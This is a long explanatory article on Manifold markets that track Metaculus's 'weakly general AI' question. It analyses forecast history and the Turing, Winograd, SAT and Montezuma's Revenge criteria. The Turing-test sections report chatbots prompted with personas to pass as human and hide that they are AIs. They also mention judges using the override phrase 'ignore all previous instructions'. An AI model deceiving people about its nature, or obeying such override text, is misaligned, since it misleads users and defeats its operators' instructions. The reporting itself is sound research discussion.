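# Manifold markets on when Metaculus will resolve its "weakly general AI" question

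## The Metaculus question and the markets that follow it

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can estimate the chance or date of a future event and earn a score for accuracy. Since 18 January 2020, its users have been forecasting when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, which the site defines as one program that can pass four particular tests. On Manifold, another website, people bet play money on future events, and several of its markets copy, cite or depend on Metaculus's questions about general AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, people in AI safety often cite those Metaculus questions as an indicator of beliefs about AI timelines. The meaning of a forecast on either site depends on who declares the outcome and by what criteria, and the two sites differ on both.

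### Scores on one site, bets on the other

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how soon human-level AI might arrive, describes Metaculus as a reputation-based aggregator and not a market. On a question about a date, each forecaster assigns probabilities across possible dates. Metaculus pools these forecasts into a community prediction, giving some users more weight than others. It publishes the median (the date by which the pool gives the event an even chance) and the 25th and 75th percentile dates. Forecasters don't put up any money. Their incentive is a score, which the AI news site The Decoder says gives them a reason to update their forecasts when news arrives. That incentive is fairly weak on this question, since forecasting can stay open until 1 January 2200 and the final scoring may be years away.

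Anyone can open a market on Manifold, and usually the person who opens it also declares the outcome. New users receive 1,000 units of the site's play money, called mana and written Ṁ, which they spend on YES or NO shares. When YES is at 29%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.29 and pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% expects to make 0.40 − 0.29 = Ṁ0.11 per share, and buys, which pushes the YES price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% buys NO at Ṁ0.71, expecting to make 0.80 − 0.71 = Ṁ0.09 per share, which pushes the YES price down. The price stops moving when neither side thinks further trading is worthwhile, which is why people read it as the crowd's probability.

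*A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the accuracy of Manifold's play-money markets by citing an analysis by Vincent Luczkow, who grouped markets by their price halfway through their lives and checked how many in each group resolved YES. The post calls the results "incredibly accurate". This is decent evidence about Manifold as a whole, but weaker evidence about one thinly traded market that closes decades from now, where even a correct bet ties up mana, the site's play money, for years. AI Impacts raises another worry, that markets cannot reward a correct bet on an event that leaves nobody around to collect. That may be a fair point about human-level AI in general, but it hardly applies to the Metaculus question, whose criteria include an exam paper and an Atari game.

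### The question and its change of name

A Metaculus user with the username "Anthony" wrote the question (number 3479). His background text, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, describes the aim of AI research as a machine able to perform "the same general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving tasks humans can". Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the question used that term at first. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still treated it as a question about the "first AGI". By January 2023 the copy in Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) had the present title, so Metaculus must have changed the name in those two years.

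The 2021 post also lists four tests that one unified system must pass, rather than four specialised programs. The system must pass a Turing test by conversing well enough that judges take it for a person; do well on the Winograd challenge, a set of language-comprehension problems; score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance exam; and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge without excessive training. According to the post, this is easier than full human-level intelligence, but success across such different domains would take some kind of impressive general ability. That was a reasonable view in 2021, before chatbots made two or three of the tests look routine.

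"First general AI system" is now the title of a separate, harder Metaculus question, number 5121. It also includes a Turing test, but a two-hour adversarial one with images and audio. It adds a robotics task (assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari), a broad test of expert knowledge and a programming benchmark. People regularly confuse the two questions. A headline that "Metaculus predicts AGI" by some year could refer to either, and their medians were more than four years apart in June 2026.

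### What Manifold users bet on

No Manifold market appears to resolve solely on the basis of Metaculus's resolution of question 3479. The existing markets are linked to Metaculus more loosely, each in a different way.

The market closest in form is Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the harder question. The user Tetraspace opened it, and it closes in 2100. It reproduces the Metaculus criteria at length. In a copy from 18 April 2026, it had 23 traders, Ṁ12,000 of volume and an expected date of 2036.38, or about May 2036. The Metaculus median for the same event was August 2032 a month earlier, according to Longterm Wiki. This gap may not reflect a large disagreement, because Manifold's expected date is a mean, and a few forecasts of very late dates can pull a mean well past the median. The Metaculus forecast for the harder question was heavily skewed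 toward late dates in June 2026, with a median of February 2033 and quartiles of March 2029 and June 2041.

The mirror settles "according to the same criteria" as the Metaculus question, so the person settling it could apply those criteria to a borderline system and reach the opposite verdict from Metaculus. A market that copied Metaculus's resolution would avoid this, but it would also copy any mistakes Metaculus made.

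Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves only after Metaculus resolves the harder question. The market's creator will then look at the winning system and settle NO if it seems general enough to call AGI. The market stood at 76%, which suggests that traders expected the creator to judge the system not general enough, but only seven people had traded, with Ṁ77 of volume, so the price is almost no evidence.

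Other bets are on the forecast itself. One answer in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030", which comes true if the estimate falls before 2030 at any moment in 2026. The estimate was May 2033 when the creator wrote the rules on 24 December 2025, so he evidently had the harder question in mind. Traders can bet on this answer without an opinion about AI, because they only have to predict what Metaculus users will think over the next few months.

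One Manifold market has no fixed criteria for weak AGI. Users vote in a monthly poll on whether it already exists, guided only by a note that a weak system need not manipulate physical objects. Traders bet on how much time will pass between a consensus yes in that poll and one in a similar poll on superintelligence. The market's creator objected to "arbitrary resolution criteria chosen by a single person". When the market opened in 2024, a third of respondents already said yes, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. By the poll's standard, weak AGI has already arrived, though the Metaculus question was still unresolved.

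### Victor Li's market

A user named Victor Li opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* His description links to Metaculus question 3479 and gives its median forecast at the time, which was 18 October 2025. Because that date fell before the market's close at the end of the year, anyone who trusted Metaculus should have started out slightly above 50%. By 15 March 2025, the price was 29%, with 268 traders and a trading volume of Ṁ41,000.

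The problems start with the settlement rule, under which the market would settle YES if weak AGI had "indeed been achieved (and is agreed upon by industry experts)". When questioned, Li said he would choose YES if he personally believed some system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He conceded that the majority was a vague measure and promised to use common sense. The four tests therefore had no formal role, although a reader following the link would take them for the criteria. One trader asked what would happen if a system definitely failed Montezuma's Revenge but experts called it weak AGI anyway. Li's recorded answers do not cover that case.

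Li's rule requires both that he is convinced and that the experts agree, so the chance of YES is the chance that he is convinced multiplied by the chance that the experts agree given that he is. Li said he basically expected weak AGI to arrive on time, but he bet NO because he doubted the experts would recognise it. A trader who gave the first condition a 90% chance and thought 29% was the right price was implicitly giving the experts about a 32% chance of agreeing (0.29 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.32). Someone less confident in the technology but more trusting of the experts could arrive at the same price, so we can't tell from the 29% alone which view a trader held.

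Another commenter, Brandon Norman, had the opposite worry, that experts from industry would oversell their products. He compared asking them to asking a car salesman how good the car is. The phrase is vague enough that he and Li could both be right if they had different experts in mind, such as company executives and cautious academics.

Meanwhile, many traders kept betting as if the Metaculus tests applied. One bought Ṁ500 of NO, citing "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" clause. Another argued that every task was done except the Turing test and unification, and someone replied that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. But Li was going to resolve the market on a different event from the one these traders were pricing. He also held NO shares in a market that he alone would decide. He was open about the bet, and nothing suggests bad faith, but a trader who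 didn't know him would have been sensible to price YES slightly lower because of it.

Li said he would settle the market on 1 January 2026. How he settled it is unclear, because the latest public copy found is from March 2025.

### Turning Metaculus dates into a Manifold price

Comparing a Metaculus median, which is a date, with a Manifold percentage takes some arithmetic. At about the start of March 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a 25th percentile of 1 September 2025 and a median of 14 October 2026. It therefore gave a chance of between 25% and 50% that such a system would be devised by the end of 2025. The date of this copy is inferred from its count of 1,581 forecasters.

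The two dates are 408 days apart, and the cumulative probability rises from 25% to 50% between them. The end of 2025 is 121 days after the first date. If the probability accumulates evenly, it rises by 25 × 121/408 ≈ 7.4 points by then, to a little over 32%. The true curve probably rises faster near the start of the interval, which would add about a point.

Two weeks later, Li's Manifold market was at 29%, close to the Metaculus forecast. The two crowds may have shared a view, but the probabilities could also have matched for unrelated reasons, because the events were different. Metaculus users were forecasting the outcome of four tests and a formal ruling, while Li's traders were, in theory, forecasting his opinion and that of unnamed experts.

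The agreement disappears under a stricter definition. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* describes a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. It stood at 5% on 22 February 2026, on a much higher volume of Ṁ230,000. The same interpolation on the Metaculus quartiles of 20 June 2026 gives weakly general AI a 27% chance by the same deadline. The readings are four months apart, so the gap is approximate, but a fivefold difference is a lot to attribute to timing, so most of it must come from the definitions.

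### How the forecast has moved

The median date moved much earlier over a long period, then slowly moved later. The Decoder reported in 2023 that forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had in early 2020, which implies that the first forecasts were for roughly 2051. The rest of the history comes from saved copies of the community prediction.

| Date of copy | Median | 25th to 75th percentile | Median lies ahead by | Source |
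|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | 2029 to 2059 | about 15 years | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| 2023 | January 2026 | not given | 2 to 3 years | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 10 September 2025 to 5 October 2029 | about 22 months | Metaculus |
| About March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 1 September 2025 to 8 May 2029 | 19 months | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 | 21 months | Metaculus |
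| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | not given | 24 months | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | not given | 25 months | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months | Metaculus |
| Probably October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 10 months | Metaculus |

The date of the last row is an inference. The question gained only 25 comments between March and June, then another 65 before this copy. That fits a four-month gap that included a controversy much better than the five-week gap implied by the other possible date, late July 2026.

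From about March 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast moved 20 months later in less than 16 months. March 2025 was a low point, so starting there somewhat exaggerates the shift. Measured from the slightly earlier copy, the median moved about 18 months later in perhaps 17 months. Either way, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later at least as fast as time passed, while AI systems were improving quickly. It would be natural to read this as forecasters losing confidence.

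They need not have lost any. When a date passes and the event has not happened, a consistent forecaster strikes out the probability on that date and spreads it over the future, and the median moves later even if no other news arrives. On the March 2025 curve, about 43% of the probability lay before 20 June 2026. Strike that out, and the median of what remains falls at the old curve's 71st percentile. Interpolating in a straight line puts that around December 2028, or a few months sooner if the curve thins out towards later dates, as it surely does. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. In other words, forecasters who had learned nothing in fifteen months except that the question was still open should have moved their dates *further* than the community did. (Some users never come back to revise, and their old curves may hold the median too early, so this shouldn't be pushed into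 a claim that the community had grown more hopeful.)

A change in who was forecasting cannot explain much of the 20-month shift in the median. The number of forecasters rose from 1,581 to about 1,700, and the roughly 120 additional forecasters would need quite extreme views to move the median that far.

A general lengthening of AI timelines probably contributed to the slip in 2025. The median for the harder question moved from around the middle of 2030 early that year to May 2033 by December. A commenter on the Manifold market about 2026 pointed out that the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI progress, had also just pushed back its dates. This explanation fits 2026 less well. The median for the harder question was April 2033 in February, according to Longterm Wiki, and February 2033 in June, while the median for question 3479 kept moving later.

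That leaves the particular tests in the question. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about trying out OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, argues that the question "seems resolved in spirit since 2020" and stays open because a unified system still has to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. If that game was holding the date back, news about it should have moved the date, and the last row of the table seems to show this. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a disputed run of the game, and the next known median is almost ten months earlier than the one before.

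The harder question has no Atari test, but its median also moved earlier, from February 2033 to 8 November 2030. Some of the movement must therefore reflect rising expectations of AI in general. Question 3479 still moved more relative to the time remaining. Its median went from 24 months away to 10, a cut of more than half, while the harder question's went from about 80 months away to 48, a cut of two fifths. The Astra run probably accounts for some of that difference, but two data points aren't enough to tell how much.

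The 25th percentile in that last copy is 23 September 2026. If the copy does date from late October, Metaculus users were giving about one chance in four to a date that had already passed. Part of this must come from old forecasts that nobody has revised, but a forecaster could also coherently believe it. Under the harder question's wording, which Tetraspace's market copies, the date that counts is when the successful system was first publicly described, however long the ruling takes. If the same convention applies here, a forecaster who put probability on September was betting that the first weakly general AI had already appeared and that Metaculus had not yet ruled on it.

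## The Turing test, Winograd and SAT requirements

If the forecasters who put probability on September 2026 are right, some system had passed all four tests by then, and Montezuma's Revenge is only one of them. Many people treat the other three as settled. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted that GPT-3 had met the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He was roughly right about the SAT. The Turing claim was premature, given what the criteria ask for, and the Winograd claim is wrong. (Whether three different models can share the credit is a separate problem, which turns on the "unified system" clause.)

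### What the Loebner silver medal required

The system must "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type" used to award the silver medal of the Loebner Prize (Metaculus, 2023). The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched in 1990. Every year the judges gave a small cash award to the most humanlike program, even if it wasn't very humanlike. No program ever won the silver medal, a one-off prize of $25,000. To win it, a program had to fool half the judges in a text conversation (International Herald Tribune, 2001).

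A blog post from May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, describes the format of the 2018 final. Four judges, four chatbots and four humans took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge exchanged instant messages with one chatbot and one human for 25 minutes, then said which was which. To win the silver medal, a chatbot had to fool two of the four judges over a total of 100 minutes of questioning.

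That was the last final of its kind. In 2019 the organiser, the British AI society AISB (2019), moved the contest into a public outreach event. Visitors knew they were chatting with programs, and the chatbot Mitsuku won its fifth title. The contest then folded. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years later, and five people forecast a median date of July 2031. It resolved as Ambiguous. Question 3479 can still resolve without the contest because it requires only a test "of the type", but somebody has to decide which tests qualify.

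The biggest uncertainty is how expert the judges must be. Metaculus administrators have said that they read the standard as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", because past Loebner transcripts contain Winograd questions, which a casual judge would be unlikely to think of. The evidence for this is mixed. In *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018), the Winograd questions come from the organiser's screening round, which used a fixed list of 20 questions with no follow-up. Mitsuku was told that if a chicken roosts with a fox "they may be eaten", and was asked what may be eaten. It answered, "Is this a riddle? Is it part of a car?" and still placed second in the screening.

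Over the years, the judges in the finals included professors of AI, but also a barrister, several journalists and the television presenter James May. The administrators' reading is a sensible way to keep the test hard, but it is probably stricter than some of the real contests.

### How language models have done

The best-known evidence comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being judged. The judge chatted with a person and an AI system in side-by-side windows and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The median game had eight messages.

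Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the actual human in 73% of its games when its prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It won 36% with a plainer prompt that gave some background on the game and told it only to convince the judge that it was human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that the researchers included to check that judges were paying attention, won 23%.

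The five-minute games were a fifth as long as a Loebner round. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a replication with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona, and it won 59% of 150 games. GPT-4.5 had won 73% of the shorter games, but the fall doesn't show that longer games help judges, since the model changed too. Meta's Llama 3.1, which appeared in both studies, is a better comparison. Among online participants, it won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. That drop could easily be chance, though it is in the direction a sceptic would predict, and nobody knows how the models would do in a full 25-minute round.

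In a Loebner final, a program that fools each judge with probability *p*, independently, would fool at least two of the four judges with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³. That comes to about 94% at GPT-4.5's rate of 73%, and about 81% at GPT-5's rate of 59%. If a program imitated people perfectly, judges could only guess, and it would get the medal 69% of the time. ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program that won 17% of its 15-minute games, would still get it about 13% of the time. A single medal would therefore prove little, so the criterion needs the word "reliably" to exclude programs that win by luck.

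All of this assumes judges like those in the study, but the administrators want better-informed ones. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a judge more accurate, which is some reason to think modest expertise wouldn't change the result. But they didn't recruit experts, and they say experts in AI or psychology might do better. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, and worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Few judges used the effective methods, though an expert panel presumably would.

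There is also direct evidence that people miss clues in the transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and tested whether software could identify which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The original judges had been right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine text, was right 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, but when the AI had used the slangy persona, Claude's score fell to 59% and the human judges' to 40%. A Loebner judge can't run a detector, so GPTZero's score doesn't count against the chatbots here, but it does suggest that a practised person might learn to notice clues that undergraduates miss.

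The best evidence on longer games comes from *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), which tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 Finnish-language games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. The researchers had expected the model to fail, because Finnish is scarcer in training data than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Colloquial language misled the judges most, because they took slang and missing commas as signs of a person and the model had learned to produce both.

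The long games are less demanding than they sound because every participant was answering one player's questions while judging another, and the median judge asked only five questions. The model was also instructed to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue. With 33 firm verdicts, the margin of error on the judges' accuracy is about 17 percentage points either way, so their true accuracy could be two in three. The result of 16 out of 36 is 44%, which passes by the usual scientific standard (judges do no better than chance) but falls just short of the half that Loebner required.

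| Test | Length of a round | Judges | Share who took the AI for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner final, 2018 format | 25 minutes | Four, of varying expertise | 50% needed for silver |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Up to 5 minutes | Students and online participants | 73% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | Online participants | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Volunteers from a university database | 44%, with 8% undecided |

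Metaculus seems to want a test that combines long, free questioning with well-informed judges, and none of these tests does. The evidence suggests that a current model could probably pass such a test if somebody ran one. Metaculus forecasters were less sure. The criteria link to a separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, on which 791 forecasters collectively gave a 60% chance. That question was still unresolved in a copy saved after forecasting closed.

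### Do refusals give a chatbot away?

Some critics of the question think that no mainstream chatbot can pass the Turing test, however capable it becomes. They argue that a judge can identify the chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because it will refuse with a stiff lecture that no person would give.

But most people can't explain how to make a chemical weapon either, so the chatbot gives itself away by lecturing, and a prompt can change that. A model playing a bored nineteen-year-old can say "lol why would i know that" without breaking any safety rule. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's success rate worked largely through this kind of change in style. Jones and Bergen accept that a model with no instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI, and point out that a developer could train the humanlike behaviour in permanently. Metaculus asks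 when a system able to pass will exist, and its criteria don't require that system to be the version on sale to the public.

Knowing too much can also give a chatbot away. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, noted that a chatbot that gives the exact population of Norway sounds less human than one that has no idea. This too depends on the chatbot's instructions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* said in 2023 that any system was unlikely to pass soon, but that fine-tuning or a good prompt would probably deal with excess knowledge fairly easily.

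The remaining objection is practical. Even if a company could build a chatbot that never lectures and never admits to being an AI, somebody has to build it and put it in front of judges, and a company that sells assistants has little commercial reason to do so. The Turing requirement could therefore remain formally unmet for years after it stopped being difficult.

### Winograd schemas and Winogrande

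The second test requires 90% or more on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge". The challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, usually in pairs that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People see this at once because they know how objects fit inside containers. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a program can't solve the pair by grammar alone, and the hope was that it would need some common sense.

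By 2019 language models were scoring over 90% on the original Winograd schemas, and researchers suspected that they were exploiting word associations instead of reasoning about the situation. So a group of researchers built Winogrande, a larger and harder set, and filtered out items that a model could guess from such associations. Winogrande replaces the pronoun with a blank, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the _ is too big", and gives "trophy" and "suitcase" as the options. The original Winogrande paper reported 94% accuracy for humans and 79.1% for the best model, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), a study that tests models on reworded Winogrande sentences.

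Metaculus gives Winogrande as an example but also allows a "comparable data set" on which people score at least 90%. The required score is four points below human accuracy on Winogrande. Each item has two options, so random guessing scores about 50%.

GPT-3 did not meet the Winograd requirement. OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model reported between 88% and 90% on the original schemas and no more than 77.7% on Winogrande. The popular claim that GPT-3 met the requirement seems to rest on its score on the original schemas, which was just under 90% even though they are the easier set. It could be argued that the original schemas count as a comparable data set because people do very well on them, but that would mean a specialised model had already met the requirement before the question opened in January 2020, and the word "robust" would have no purpose.

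GPT-4 came closer but also fell short, scoring 87.5% after seeing a few worked examples. Researchers usually test on Winogrande's 1,267 validation items because the answers to the official test set aren't public. On that set, 90% is 1,141 correct answers and 87.5% is about 1,109, a gap too large to put down to luck. The other general models that *WinoWhat* lists did worse, with Google's Gemma 2 27B at 83.7% and the largest Llama 2 at 80.2%.

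The frontier models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, and it would be surprising if none of them could reach 90%. A ruling still requires an actual score, which anyone with access to a model could get by running 1,267 two-choice questions in an afternoon. The validation answers have been online for years, so a model may have memorised some of them, but the Metaculus criteria have never limited training data for this test, as they did for the SAT.

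### The SAT and the clause that disappeared

The third test requires a 75th-percentile score on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT from about 2015 to 2020, which means doing at least as well as three quarters of the students who took the exam that year. The section is scored from 200 to 800, and Metaculus gives 600 as the 75th-percentile score for 2016. Most questions are multiple choice, and students fill in a number for the rest. The questions cover algebra, data analysis and some geometry. In a typical one, the student finds the equation of a line shown on a grid.

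The system must work from "just images of the exam pages". This was demanding in 2020, because the leading language models couldn't take images. A program would have had to read printed text, formulas and diagrams before it could start on the mathematics.

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile, according to OpenAI's technical report of March 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 590, ten points below the required score. Mollick's claim about GPT-4 is therefore right about the score but not strictly about the method, because OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added an image only where a question needed one. Current models routinely read photographed pages and solve much harder mathematics, so nobody seriously doubts that they would pass if someone ran the exam in the required form.

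For years, a much bigger obstacle was the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Older copies of the criteria require the system to have had "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data", but allow other mathematics problems that are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams. The limit was clearly meant to exclude programs that had memorised the answers, since memorising them doesn't show mathematical ability.

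Hardly anyone could have certified that a model met this requirement. Developers train language models on text from the web, where past SAT papers, answer keys and forum threads about single questions are common. Companies rarely publish their training data, so an outsider can't count the exams in it. An outsider can sometimes show that a paper was in the data by getting the model to reproduce its questions, but a model that fails to reproduce them may still have been trained on them. Even a cooperative developer would have had to decide whether 40 questions scattered over 40 web pages count as an exam, and whether a practice paper that copies the SAT's style is "arguably distinct". One trader on Manifold bet that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and predicted that nobody would bother to exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria".

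Read literally, the clause probably disqualified GPT-4 and every later model. To qualify, a developer would have had to filter SAT material out of a new model's training data, which would have cost money and brought no commercial benefit.

Copies of the question from February and March 2026 no longer contain the clause. It is unclear exactly when and why Metaculus removed it. People were still quoting it in arguments over the AI forecasts that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, so Metaculus probably removed it after that, most likely because it had become impossible to check.

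Removing the clause made the question's requirements easier to meet, so in principle the median forecast should have moved to an earlier date. But between March 2025 and June 2026 it only moved to later dates. Either Metaculus had removed the clause before March 2025, or most forecasters had never expected anyone to enforce it.

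## The Montezuma's Revenge requirement

The fourth test limits a system's playing time, much as the SAT test once limited its training data. In the wording that Our World in Data reproduces, the system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Specialised programs can find all the rooms, but they usually need more play than that. In 2025 a leading general model scored no points. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra played through level 3, and people had to ask what each phrase in the requirement means.

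### Why the game was hard for learning programs

The player steers an explorer called Panama Joe through a ruined temple. Monsters, laser gates and lava all kill him in one hit, according to Lobsterzelda's game description in *Lobsterzelda's A2600 Montezuma's Revenge in 03:00.55*. Joe has to reach a treasure room in the bottom left corner, where he has a few seconds to grab treasure before he falls through the floor to the next level. The first of the three levels has 24 rooms, several behind doors that need a key.

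A reinforcement-learning program begins by pressing buttons more or less at random. When its score rises, it becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. This works well in a game like Breakout, where even a random player soon scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key in the first room, and reaching it takes about 70 moves (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). Suppose half the available moves were acceptable at every step and any other move was fatal. A random player would then reach the key about once in 2⁷⁰, or 10²¹, attempts. The real odds are much better because many wrong moves only waste time, but a program can still play for weeks without scoring. DQN, the DeepMind program that had learned many other Atari games by 2015, scored nothing on this one (Carlson, 2026, *TopoExplore*).

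Later programs got further because their designers rewarded exploration itself. Random Network Distillation gives a program a bonus for reaching screens that a second network predicts badly, which tend to be screens it has rarely seen. The bonus shrinks as the screens become familiar, so the program can leave a promising doorway and never return to it. Go-Explore deals with this by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there and tries random moves.

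### A budget of 21.6 million frames

The Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames. Researchers usually let a program choose one action every four frames, which gives it 5.4 million decisions. (Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, put the emulator at 30 frames a second. On that figure the budget would be half as large.)

| Program | Frames | Hours of play at 60 frames a second |
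|---|---|---|
| Metaculus limit | 21.6 million | 100 |
| Go-Explore, median to reach the 24th room in Carlson's runs | 42 million | 194 |
| Random Network Distillation, allowance in Carlson's comparison | 100 million | 463 |
| Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado's agent | 200 million | 926 |
| Agent57, DeepMind | tens of billions | more than 46,000 |

Go-Explore comes closest to the 100-hour limit. Carlson reran it 50 times for up to 60 million frames each, and it found all 24 rooms in 62% of the runs. The median successful run took 42 million frames, about twice the limit, but some may have finished within it. Go-Explore typically reached its fifth room after about a million frames, or less than five hours of play.

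But those hours make Go-Explore look more efficient than it is. Go-Explore returned to a room by loading a saved state of the emulator, which uses no frames, while a person would often have to play the whole route again. The game also ran deterministically, so a sequence of moves that worked once would always work. Carlson's version used some knowledge of the game when choosing where to explore, such as whether Joe could hold one more key in the same spot. At the end of this phase, Go-Explore has a list of successful moves but still needs further training to turn them into a skill.

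Wayfarer is a fairer comparison with a human player, because it learns from one continuous game, without saved states. Lintunen and Machado designed it to discover reusable skills, such as moving right and descending a ladder, so that it can reach the first key in a few large decisions instead of 70 small ones. After nearly four hours of play, 0.4% of its training, it had seen only the first room. After 926 hours, it outscored the similar programs they tested but did no better than the human reference player.

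Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark in 2020. *Atari early*, a blog post about the result, says this was probably enough to settle a prediction from a 2016 survey about AI outperforming professional game testers. The result didn't count toward the Metaculus requirement, which is based on rooms explored and hours of play rather than score. Even a program that met that requirement would not have resolved the question by itself, because one unified system has to pass all four tests and an Atari agent can't hold a conversation or take the SAT.

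### Language models before Astra

General models, by contrast, understood the game but couldn't play it. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o four recent frames and a list of available actions, and asked which action it would take "to beat the game". GPT-4o correctly said that the goal was to retrieve the key, but it failed to time its jumps and scored 0, against 4,753 for a human. In Freeway, where the player mostly has to keep walking up the screen to cross a road, it scored 21 to the human's 29.6.

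This test was hard, but it measured a slightly different ability from the one Metaculus requires. The prompt had no place for notes on earlier attempts, so GPT-4o couldn't learn that a particular jump had killed it the last ten times. The Metaculus requirement allows up to 100 hours to learn from such mistakes. A score of 0 without memory doesn't show that a model with memory would also have failed, although the trouble with timing suggests that GPT-4o would have.

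These models struggle with timing partly because they respond slowly. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on 1990s video games, played in real time from the raw screen. By the time a model had chosen an action, the choice was out of date, so the researchers made a second version, VideoGameBench Lite, in which the game pauses while the model decides. The best models completed 0.48% of the real-time benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite one. The Lite version covers fewer games, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but no model got past the opening of a game in either version, which suggests that most of the difficulty remained even without the delay.

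*AtariBench*, by Fu and colleagues, found similar results with newer models. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, in runs of 30 seconds of game time, with the game paused during every decision. Specialised programs came first in 14 of the 16 games for which a trained one was available. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving. When given a long history of their own play, they sometimes looped through old sequences of moves whatever the screen showed. The 20 games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, because the researchers avoided games with sparse feedback that a person couldn't grasp from a 30-second clip.

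All of these models are older than Astra. Their failures explain why people were surprised in September, but they are weak evidence about what Astra can do.

### Joey Krug's run

In September 2026 Joey Krug had GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's new flagship model, play Montezuma's Revenge. Astra played through level 3, which Lobsterzelda describes as the last level. The game often stood still while the model reasoned, and Krug was unsure whether the run met the exact criteria of the Metaculus question. There appears to be no public list of the rooms Astra entered, and no later public run that would resolve these doubts.

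Getting that far by luck is hard in a game with locked doors and one-hit deaths, so Astra, with its harness (the software that feeds a model the game and carries out its actions), can evidently play Montezuma's Revenge in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether Astra has passed the test.

The weakest point is the number of rooms. Level 1 has 24, but the player's goal is to reach the treasure room, so Astra could have finished the level without seeing them all. Players who are trying to finish skip whatever they can. Lobsterzelda beat all three levels in just over three minutes, using software that lets a player choose every input exactly. A model told to finish the game has the same reason to skip side rooms, while one told to get a high score has more reason to explore them. Krug's instructions therefore matter a lot.

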